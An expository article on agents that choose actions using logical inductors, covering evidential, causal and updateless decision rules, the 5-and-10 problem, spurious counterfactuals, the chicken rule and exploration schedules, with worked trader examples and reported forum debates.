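# Choosing actions with logical inductors, and the conflict with updatelessness

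## Logical inductors and the decision rules they are plugged into

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the idea in 2016. Decision theory, a much older field, studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. Researchers have combined the two by asking how an agent should choose if its beliefs are those of a logical inductor. Most of this work appeared between 2016 and 2021, largely as posts on research forums, and it soon ran into a conflict. An agent that keeps learning mathematics can lose payoffs that it would have won by fixing its plan earlier, but fixing the plan early means basing it on poor beliefs.

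### Uncertainty about a calculation

Probability theory was built for uncertainty about the world, such as the result of an unseen coin toss, and does not cover uncertainty about the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. Any programmer can write a program that prints this digit, but for someone who has not run it, 10% looks like a sensible probability that the digit is a 7.

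The axioms of probability forbid the answer of 10%. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a reasoner who obeys the axioms must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to the denial, so the probability of a 7 must be zero. The axioms therefore describe a reasoner who already knows every mathematical truth, a difficulty that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950.

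### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and his co-authors replace full consistency with a weaker requirement that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. Their algorithm can be pictured as a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the sentence's probability. Prices change as the algorithm runs. P_n is the list of all prices at stage n, so P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that after n steps the algorithm gives the sentence φ a probability of 75%.

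The market runs alongside a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a growing list of established sentences. In the standard example, the list at stage n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. If an agent also observes the world, the list can include its observations.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. At each stage n it issues orders based on the prices so far, and it must compute them in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that the market can settle even when sentences refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence might amount to "my price at this stage is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true and buyers profit; at 50 cents or more it is false and sellers profit. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying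 to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which the market settles. A continuous trader that goes from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

At each stage, a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false to sentences that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all stages, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share at every stage would risk a few dollars until the deductive process published the theorem, and would then gain 50 cents a stage without end. A trader can also exploit the market through arbitrage, by repeatedly buying a share in each of two sentences for less than a dollar in total when at least one of them must be true, even if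 no proof ever settles which.

A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market relative to the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction simulates a growing pool of traders and, at each stage, uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the pool cannot exploit the market.

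The logical induction criterion constrains prices only in the long run, but an agent has to act at a particular stage. Setting every price at stage 23 to zero would still leave the sequence a logical inductor, because one bad stage gives no trader unbounded profit. The proofs also give no useful bound on how long the prices take to become well behaved.

### What the prices come to reflect

The paper derives a long list of properties from the criterion, and the later arguments about decisions lean on three of them.

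Logical inductors learn patterns before they can prove them. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write and slow to check. For large n, the inductor gives it a probability close to 1 by stage n, perhaps long before anyone could finish the run.

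Logical inductors give calibrated odds on sequences they cannot predict. Suppose that a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence are true, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. Then the price P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If nobody can efficiently predict very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10% until the inductor has the resources to compute the digit. The parity of such a digit can therefore serve as a fair coin, which the literature on updatelessness calls a logical coin.

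The prices also become accurate for sentences about the inductor's own computation, such as "P_n(φ_n) lies between 0.6 and 0.7". For sequences of such sentences, the price tends to 1 where the claim holds and to 0 where it fails, provided that P_n(φ_n) is not too near either end of the interval. This condition matters because a price can stay very close to a threshold. For example, if a sentence asserts that its own price at stage n is below 80%, its price converges to 80% and stays so close to it that no trader can predict which side it will fall on. An agent whose decision rule has a cut-off in its own probabilities will face this unpredictability.

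### Expected values

To choose actions an agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some formula defines exactly, though the inductor may not have computed it yet. The output of a long program will do, and a bounded quantity on another scale can be rescaled to fit. Its expected value at stage n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × (P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + P_n(X > 2/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)).

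Suppose n is 10 and the inductor is certain that X is either 0.5 or 1, with 30% on 1. The first five terms in the sum are 1 and the last five are 0.3, so the total is 6.5 and E_10(X) is 0.65, the same as the ordinary average 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.

Conditional probability has its usual form, P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), capped at 1 because early prices can be incoherent enough to push the ratio above 1. This is the fair price of a conditional contract, a bet on φ that is cancelled if ψ turns out false. Using these conditional probabilities in the sum above gives the conditional expectation E_n(X | ψ), the expected value of X supposing that ψ holds. When P_n(ψ) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the paper sets every probability conditional on ψ to 1 for convenience. Every quantity then gets its highest possible expected value, so the expectation carries no information about X.

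### Three rules for choosing

An agent chooses an action A and wants to maximise its utility U. The main decision rules all rank the options by an expected value of U, but they differ in what they suppose when they evaluate an option.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the action a that maximises E(U | A = a). It treats the action as a piece of news and asks how good the news would be.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the action a that maximises E(U | do(A = a)). The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs: cut the action off from its own causes, set it to a, and let only its effects change.
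- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, picks a policy π, a function from observations to actions, that maximises E(U | A() = π). Here A() is the output of the agent's decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, and the expectation uses the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. On observing o, the agent then does π(o).

The first two rules lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

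Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one. CDT treats the contents as already fixed. If q is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the agent takes both. UDT also takes one box, because the predictor anticipated the output of the same algorithm that is now choosing. Philosophers still disagree about the case. Some favor taking both boxes because doing so adds $1,000 to whatever is there, while others favor taking one because people who do so usually leave with the million.

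Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that neither EDT nor CDT is adequate. Against EDT, they describe an investor who gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest and perfect predictor learns whether the scandal is coming and sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. The investor knows all this when it reads the letter. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million; given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An investor disposed to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, while one disposed to refuse loses about $0.6 million.

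One argument against CDT uses a blackmailer who can plant a virus that will cost the victim $150 million unless the victim hands over $100 million. The blackmailer plants it only when confident that the victim will pay. Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. A UDT agent compares whole policies. Agents with a policy of paying get blackmailed and agents with a policy of refusing do not, so it refuses. The drawback is that it refuses even after seeing the virus in place, when refusing looks like the worse option, because it follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

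### What if the agent did otherwise?

All three formulas suppose that the agent takes each action in turn. This is odd when the agent is a deterministic program, because its code and inputs determine its output, which is a mathematical fact like a digit of pi. If the program outputs "one box", then "the program outputs two boxes" is a contradiction, and asking what would have happened if it had output "two boxes" is like asking what would follow if the 87,653rd digit of pi were different. Soares and Fallenstein call an answer to such a question a logical counterfactual, and state that no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists.

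The problem affects each rule differently. An EDT agent that is sure it will not take an action gives that action probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the conditional expectation is then zero divided by zero. CDT avoids this division by intervening on the causal graph. But the intervention changes one physical action and leaves everything causally separate from it unchanged, including any exact copy of the agent, so CDT can end up evaluating a world in which one program gives two different outputs. UDT needs logical counterfactuals because it supposes something about the agent's algorithm itself.

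Ordinary logic doesn't help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always outputs Low, where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. One version of UDT searches for proofs of the form "if the program outputs this, the payoff is that", starting with the best payoff. Because the program never outputs Med, there is a valid proof that if it outputs Med the payoff is 3, so a search that reaches Med before High will recommend Med. The error doesn't occur when the procedure analyses only its own output, but this exception depends on a special feature of self-reference and leaves the general question unanswered.

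Logical inductors avoid part of this problem. Before the inductor has determined what the agent will do, P_n(A = a) can be positive for several actions at once, so E_n(U | A = a) is well defined for each of them. In 2015, before logical inductors existed, Soares and Fallenstein suggested that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics might help explain logical counterfactuals.

Sources disagree on whether an agent should judge actions by their conditional expectations. The same two authors describe an agent that would take its best action only if a cosmic ray hit its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent should expect to be damaged, even though the damage has nothing to do with how good the action is. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a forum essay, defends the conditional expectation, arguing that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional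 ones will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But it grants that EDT agents do silly things in at least one known problem.

The goal is to design an agent that consults P_n at step n, values each action by the inductor's expectations, and does well over a long run of decisions, including ones in which somebody predicts its choice. Such agents are called logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) agents. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, April 2017), a post, describes two problems with this approach. First, an agent gets no evidence about the actions it does not take, so a mistaken estimate of one of them can last indefinitely. Second, no one knew how to make an agent choose its policy as though it had not yet carried out a computation, so an agent that learns a mathematical fact can lose a payoff it would earlier have committed itself to winning.

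## The basic agent, and how it can settle on the worse option

The simplest agent built on a logical inductor runs the inductor to stage n, computes the expected utility conditional on each action, and takes the action with the highest value. This agent, usually called LIEDT, uses evidential decision theory with the inductor's prices as its beliefs.

Garrabrant tries this design on the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. In his version the agent faces the choice at every stage. Its output at stage n is A_n, which is 5 or 10, and its utility U_n is A_n/10, so taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent follows this rule:

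A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

A sensible agent would take 10 at every stage from some point on. Garrabrant shows that the logical induction criterion does not guarantee this, because there is a logical inductor for which the agent's choices converge to 5.

### How one trader can hold the prices

The construction relies on conditional contracts, which a trader can assemble from ordinary shares. To buy a contract on φ given ψ at price p, the trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells p shares of ψ. If p equals P_n(φ | ψ), the sale brings in what the purchase costs. If ψ is false, these shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − p when φ is true and loses p when φ is false. The trader can bundle such contracts, one for each threshold in the formula for E_n, into a contract that pays the value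 of U_n if the agent takes a given action.

Garrabrant builds an inductor much like the one in *Logical Induction*, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. This trader uses all of it on conditional contracts that hold E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) near 0.5 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) near 0. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
2. Its utility is 0.5. The wealthy trader priced the contracts conditional on 5 correctly, so it loses nothing on them.
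3. The contracts conditional on 10 are void, because the agent did not take 10. The wealthy trader loses nothing on these either, although it priced them wrongly.
4. The wealthy trader enters the next round with all its money and does the same again.

Step 4 assumes that the deductive process publishes A_n and U_n in time for round n + 1, so that no money stays tied up in unsettled bets. If publication takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a subsequence of rounds that are far enough apart.

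A small example shows why other traders cannot correct the price. Suppose the wealthy trader has $100, and a second trader with $1 has worked out that taking 10 is worth 1. The contract conditional on taking 10 costs one cent, so the second trader spends its dollar on 100 of them. The wealthy trader sells them and sets aside $99 of its own money to cover the possible loss.

| Round | Agent takes | Contracts conditional on 5, price $0.50 | Contracts conditional on 10, price $0.01 | Wealthy trader afterwards | Second trader afterwards |
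|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | pay $0.50 | void, stakes returned | $100 | $1 |
| 2 | 5 | pay $0.50 | void, stakes returned | $100 | $1 |
| 3 | 5 | pay $0.50 | void, stakes returned | $100 | $1 |
| 4, if the agent took 10 | 10 | void, stakes returned | pay $1.00 | $1 | $100 |

If the agent took 10 even once, the two traders would swap fortunes and the wealthy one would lose control of the price. But the agent will not take 10 until the price rises, and the second trader cannot raise the price until it has more money. In this simplified market, the wealthy trader can keep control with a smaller advantage, needing only slightly more money than everyone betting against it. This is because the agent keeps taking 5 as long as the contract conditional on 10 costs less than 50 cents, and just below that price a buyer and a seller risk almost the same amount.

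Other pricing mistakes are either corrected or harmless. If the market valued 5 at 0.9, the agent would take 5, the contracts would pay 0.5, and their buyers would lose 40 cents on each. If the market valued 5 at 0.1 and 10 at 1, the estimate for 5 might stay wrong forever, but the agent would be taking 10 anyway. The harmful mistake is to undervalue the better action so much that the agent never takes it. A trader that began rich and was mistaken about 10 rather than hostile would have the same effect, because the agent would never take 10 and reveal the error.

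### Why learning the pattern does not help

Logical inductors learn patterns that are easy to write down, such as "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1", so the price of that sentence tends to 1. In logic, however, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. Since the agent takes 5, "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 0" is also true, and its price tends to 1 as well.

The agent's estimate depends on the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" divided by the price of "A_n = 10". Both prices tend to zero because the inductor learns that the agent takes 5. The logical induction criterion makes the difference between them tend to zero too, but it does not control their ratio. For example, if the prices are $0.00001 and $0.001, they differ by less than a tenth of a cent, but the conditional probability is 1% when it should be 100%. A trader can profit from the difference, but if the price of "A_n = 10" falls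 fast enough, the total profit over all rounds is finite, which the criterion allows.

### The same failure in agents that search for proofs

Researchers had found this problem before logical inductors existed, in agents that choose by searching for proofs about their own actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe one such agent choosing between the same two bills. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the payoff is x, and if the agent outputs 10, the payoff is y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5, and otherwise it outputs 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes 5, even though the payoff is just the number on the bill.

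The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some sentence P, then it can prove P. Let P be "if the agent outputs 5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search finds it.
2. The proof gives x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The payoff is then 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true because its condition is false.
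4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof of P and outputs 5.

The statement that taking 10 would pay nothing is true only because the agent does not take 10. Such statements are called spurious counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant use the term for any case where a method of evaluating actions wrongly marks one as bad and the agent therefore avoids it. With a logical inductor, avoiding the action removes the evidence that would correct the estimate, whereas with proof search it makes the bad estimate true.

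The example slightly favours the bad outcome, because the agent takes 10 only by default and acts on a proof only to take 5. An agent that instead looks for any proof about what the two actions pay, shortest first, and takes the better one will find the obvious proof and take 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on the obvious proof being short. If the payoff comes from a program that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about as short, so the agent finds the spurious one first. Making the agent uncertain doesn't reliably prevent this, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case.

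*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) proves a more exact result about how the order of the search matters, for a simple class of agents. Each agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will eventually stop, and so whether any sentence has a proof. No real computer could do this. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" has a proof. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

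Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tries for each action. With the two bills, and ties going to 10, it takes 5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for 10 is below both $5 and the first payoff it tries for 5. An agent that first tries $0 for 10 and $5 for 5 will therefore take 5. The Löbian argument works here because the agent can reason about its own search order and conclude that it will find the spurious proof first, if that proof exists.

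### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If there is, it takes that action at once.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) shows that, if the axioms prove only true statements, this rule removes the spurious proofs without ever being triggered. The axioms can't prove that the agent will not take 10, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking 10, and the axioms would have proved something false. Now suppose the axioms proved "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0". They also prove "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10", which follows directly from the program that sets the payoff. Together these imply that the agent does not take 10, which the axioms can't prove. The agent therefore finds only the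 true payoff for each action and takes 10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

An agent can also play chicken without a separate rule. In the forum post *From halting oracles to modal logic*, the agent first checks, one action at a time, whether any action provably leads to the best payoff. With the two bills, it might start by checking whether taking 5 provably pays $10. Since 5 really pays $5, that could have a proof only if the agent provably did not take 5. But if there were a proof, the agent would take 5, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, and the agent moves on to 10, finds that taking it provably pays $10, and takes it. As Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, this contradiction keeps the agent from making the mistake that the same procedure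 makes about the program that always outputs Low.

Benson-Tilsen models a designer who knows the possible actions and payoffs but not which action leads to which payoff. He proves that the only search order that guarantees the best available result starts by checking the highest possible payoff for every action.

He is not satisfied with the rule, though. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent immediately takes any action that has probability zero, but the action might end up with an infinitesimal probability instead, and then the rule would not apply.

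Logical inductors have a version of this weakness. The wealthy trader's scheme works when the price of "A_n = 10" is very small but above zero, so the convention for conditioning on a sentence with price zero doesn't prevent it. That convention happens to work like a chicken rule, because if the price reached zero, it would make E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) equal to 1 and the agent would take 10.

### Replies to the construction

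Slepnev replied under Garrabrant's post that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule. He concluded that the difficulty comes from the approximation, not the ideal it approximates. He is right about the 5-and-10 problem, since an agent that knows exactly which sentences have proofs can take 10. But an agent with limited computing power has to approximate, and the inductor is meant to supply the approximation.

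The researcher Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability could fix this example, and suggested how to build them into an inductor. The inductor would have to keep its prices consistent with the basic rules of logic at every stage and give probability 1 to every sentence already proved. Because "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a short proof, "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" would have exactly the same price as "A_n = 10". Their ratio would be 1 however small the two prices were, so the wealthy trader could not push it down.

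Eisenstat, however, considered the example only an illustration. The motivating cases are those in which the agent cannot prove an action's payoff with the computing power it has, and must generalize from past results. For example, suppose the payoff of 10 depends on a program that takes far longer than n steps to run. At stage n the inductor has no proof of the action's payoff, so a low price for 10 does not contradict anything it has proved. The wealthy trader can hold the price down as before, and the agent never gets the results that would show the price is wrong. Eisenstat thought this problem would need new ideas.

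Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the difficulty or just one way for the agent to fail. Eisenstat replied that the behavior of a logical inductor is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. This seems a fair defense of the method, but Garrabrant's construction only proves that a logical inductor can lock the agent into taking 5. It doesn't estimate how often an inductor built without a favored trader would do so.

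William_S also proposed a repair. At each decision, the inductor would bring in new traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, in the hope that the wealthy trader would then lose money. Eisenstat answered that raising the probability of an action doesn't settle any bets on it. The wealthy trader's contracts are void whenever the agent doesn't take 10, whatever probability the market gave to 10. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes 10, which is why Garrabrant's first remedy forces the agent to do so.

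## Adding exploration: by what rule, and how often

Garrabrant's first remedy is a rule that makes the agent take every action now and then, whether or not it looks best. A step on which the rule forces the action is called an exploration step. When exploration forces the action the agent was avoiding, the contracts on that action settle and the wealthy trader loses money.

Suppose again that one trader has $100 and another has $1, and that the wealthy one keeps the price of contracts conditional on 10 just below 50 cents. The poorer trader stakes all its money on these contracts at every step. Each time the agent explores and takes 10, the poorer trader doubles its money at the other's expense. After six explorations it has $64 and the other has $37, which is too little to keep the price down, so the agent starts taking 10 by choice. A wealthy trader that started with $1,000,000 would keep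 control for longer, but would still lose it after nineteen explorations.

### Two rules for exploring

The agent needs a way to decide when to explore, but it is a deterministic program and cannot choose at random. It can get the effect of random choice from the inductor's predictions of the agent's actions.

The threshold rule tells the agent to take any action whose probability is below a small number ε. Garrabrant's version for the two bills goes through these cases in order and stops at the first that applies:

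1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take 5.
4. Otherwise take 10.

Let ε be 1%, and suppose the agent has learned that 10 is better. If the price of "A_n = 5" were 0.2 cents, the agent would take 5 and anyone holding the share would make almost a dollar, so traders buy and the price rises. If the price were 3 cents, the agent would take 10 and the sellers would keep the 3 cents, so traders sell and the price falls. The price ends up very close to 1 cent, and the agent takes 5 on about 1% of steps.

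This is the chicken rule with strong belief in place of proof. Because the threshold is above zero, the rule also covers actions with a tiny but positive probability. The drawback is that this agent actually explores, unlike the proof-based one.

Garrabrant's exact claim is that the lower density of taking 5 is at most ε. This means the share of steps on which the agent has taken 5 keeps returning to about ε or less, though it may rise in between, because exploration steps may come in long runs that nobody can foresee. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar case, in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the parity of one distant digit of pi decides whether all the sentences in a block are true. A price of 50% is right for each sentence before its block is settled, but after a long block of true sentences, the running frequency of true sentences is far above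 50%.

The other rule uses a self-referential sentence S_n, which is true exactly when

P_n(S_n) < ε.

The agent explores when S_n is true. As with the sentence about its own price being below 80%, the price of S_n converges to ε. If traders could efficiently identify steps on which S_n was more likely than its price implied, they could buy it then and make unlimited profits, which the logical induction criterion forbids. So neither the inductor nor any other polynomial-time method can do much better than assigning S_n probability ε. Anyone with enough computing power to compute P_n(S_n) exactly can tell when the agent will explore, which matters in problems with a stronger predictor.

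S_n determines when the agent explores but not which action it takes. The usual choice is the action with the lowest P_n(A_n = a | S_n), the one the agent least expects to take if it explores. This spreads exploration evenly, so with k actions the agent takes each one with a long-run frequency of at least ε/k.

### LIEDT and LICDT defined

Using S_n has the advantage that "the agent explores" becomes a sentence in its own right, on which the inductor can condition. The standard definitions of the two main agents depend on this. At step n, both agents run the inductor for n steps. If S_n is true, they explore as described. If S_n is false, they choose as follows:

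- LIEDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a).
- LICDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

The agent that got stuck on 5 was LIEDT without the exploration clause. The clause keeps the probability of every action positive, so neither agent divides by zero.

LICDT evaluates each action by what happens when the agent takes it as an exploration. Since the inductor cannot predict exploration, conditioning on it is meant to remove correlations between an action and the agent's reasons for taking it, just as assigning a drug at random in a medical trial keeps the patients who take it from differing systematically from the rest. The aim is to imitate causal decision theory. For an action that the agent takes only when exploring, the two formulas give the same value. They can differ only for actions that the agent also takes by choice, and only if the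 payoff depends on whether the agent was exploring or choosing, as it does with some predictors and in some hostile worlds.

Both agents learn the best action in the simplest kind of problem. Suppose the payoff depends only on the action, in a way that is the same at every step and for every agent, and no two actions pay the same. Then LIEDT and LICDT both converge to taking the best action on every step except exploration steps. The proof goes like this for the two bills:

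1. Exploration keeps the price of "A_n = 10" from falling much below ε/2, because the agent takes each bill on about half of its explorations.
2. The inductor learns that taking 10 pays 1, so the difference between the prices of "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" tends to zero.
3. The difference now controls the ratio. With ε at 1%, the price of "A_n = 10" stays near half a cent or more. Once the difference is below a hundredth of that, the conditional probability of a payoff of 1 is at least 99%.
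4. The true values are 0.5 and 1, so the agent ranks the actions correctly as soon as each estimate is within 0.25 of the truth.

The same reasoning applies to LICDT, because "A_n = 10 and S_n" also keeps a probability of about ε/2.

Step 3 also shows why the agent learns more slowly when ε is small. *Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemical forum essay, points out that estimates conditional on an unlikely event are worse in general, because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the price being divided.

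### How often to explore

With a fixed ε, the agent never gets closer to acting optimally. At ε = 1%, exploration forces an agent using S_n to take the $5 bill on about one step in 200. It loses 0.5 units of utility each time, or about 2,500 units after a million steps. Garrabrant warns that exploring at a fixed rate could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions if a forced action could do serious harm.

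The agent could instead let the chance of exploring shrink as n grows. The chance must tend to zero, so that the losses become negligible on average, but slowly enough that the expected number of explorations is infinite. If that number were finite, a trader with enough money could pay for all the explorations and still control the price.

| Chance of exploring at step n | Tends to zero? | Expected explorations over all steps | Expected explorations on steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … |
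|---|---|---|---|
| always 1% | no | unlimited | unlimited |
| 1/2^n | yes | 1 | about 0.3 |
| 1/n | yes | unlimited | 1 |

A chance of 1/2^n falls too fast. After step 20, the chance that the agent ever explores again is about one in a million.

If the agent explores with chance 1/n on step n, the expected number of explorations grows without limit, though slowly, reaching about 14 in the first million steps. This may not be enough if the most important decisions come on steps that are powers of 2. A wealthy trader can misprice 10 on those steps and leave the market alone on the others, where the agent learns to take 10. The chances of exploring on steps 2, 4, 8 and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the trader expects to pay for only one exploration in total.

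Traders can even prevent exploration on those steps. At step 2^m the threshold is 1/2^m, and the agent explores into 10 only if the price of "A_n = 10" is below it. A trader can keep the price just above the threshold by buying shares, so the agent takes 5 and never tests the false price for 10. The shares turn out worthless, but each loses only about 1/2^m of a dollar, so a trader who buys one on every such step loses about a dollar in total.

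Other efficiently computable exploration rates that tend to zero have the same weakness. However slowly the rate falls, a trader can choose steps so far apart that the chances of exploring on those steps have a finite sum.

### Density-zero exploration

Garrabrant proposed a scheme that satisfies both requirements on every set of steps a trader could compute in advance. It gives each efficiently computable set X of steps a weight p(X) above zero, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weights can be computed by assigning them to programs that provably run in polynomial time. If step n is the k-th member of X, then X adds p(X)/k to the chance of exploring at step n. If n is not in X, it adds nothing. The total chance is

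r_n = the sum of p(X) × X_n over all sets X, where X_n is 1/k if n is the k-th member of X and 0 otherwise.

On any infinite set X, the chances of exploring add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound. Exploration is therefore unlimited within the powers of 2, and within any sparser infinite set that a trader might compute.

It is less obvious that r_n tends to zero, since infinitely many sets contribute to it. Suppose we want r_n below 1%. Because the weights add up to 1, some finite number of sets, say fifty, hold 99.5% of the weight, and the rest together can never add more than 0.5%. Once n is past the 200th member of each infinite set among the fifty, and past the last member of each finite one, each of the fifty contributes at most 1/200 of its weight. Together they then add less than 0.5%, so r_n is below 1%. The same argument works for any target, although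 n may have to be very large if one of the sets is sparse.

Traders can see the inductor's prices, so they seem able to pick out sets of steps that are not efficiently computable, contrary to the argument for considering only efficiently computable sets. For example, a trader could act only on steps when some sentence is priced above 50 cents, and it may be impossible to tell which steps those are without running the inductor. The agent sees the same prices, so the weights could probably be extended to cover such rules.

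A more practical difficulty is that the guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. Counting only its own contribution, the expected number of explorations in a set of weight p(X) reaches 1 when 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k reaches 1/p(X). This takes about 12,400 members for a weight of 0.1, 272 million for a weight of 0.05, and 10^43 for a weight of 0.01. At most 100 sets can have a weight of 0.01 or more, so nearly all sets take even longer. A fixed ε of 1% gives one expected exploration per 100 members of any set. Even when an exploration does happen, it may not be enough to bankrupt a wealthy trader, or it may go to the wrong action. Density-zero exploration removes the long-run loss from exploring, but it makes the agent learn about rare kinds of decision extremely slowly.

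### When news of an exploration arrives late

Prescribing a chance r_n does not by itself guarantee exploration, because the agent consults prices instead of tossing coins. Let S_n now be true exactly when P_n(S_n) < r_n, and suppose the agent explored only finitely often on some infinite set X. On every later step in X, S_n would be false, so its price would be at least r_n. A trader could sell one share of S_n on each of these steps, collect at least p(X)/k on the k-th, and never pay anything out. The logical induction criterion forbids such unlimited income, so the agent must explore infinitely often on X.

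One researcher objected that the trader might have to wait a long time to find out whether S_n was true. Until the deductive process settles S_n, each share sold could still cost the trader $1. If these possible losses grow without limit, the trader does not count as exploiting the market. If the trader sells only after its earlier sales have settled, it may skip so many steps that its total income stays finite. For example, suppose the chance of exploring at step n is 1/n and the result of step n arrives at stage 2^n. A trader with one open sale at a time sells on steps 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. It collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which totals less than $1.82.

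The researcher later withdrew the objection. In this example, the steps 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on form an efficiently computable set. Density-zero exploration therefore gives the set its own weight p, and explores on the k-th of these steps with probability at least p/k. A trader that sells only on these steps collects at least p × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound, and never has more than one sale open.

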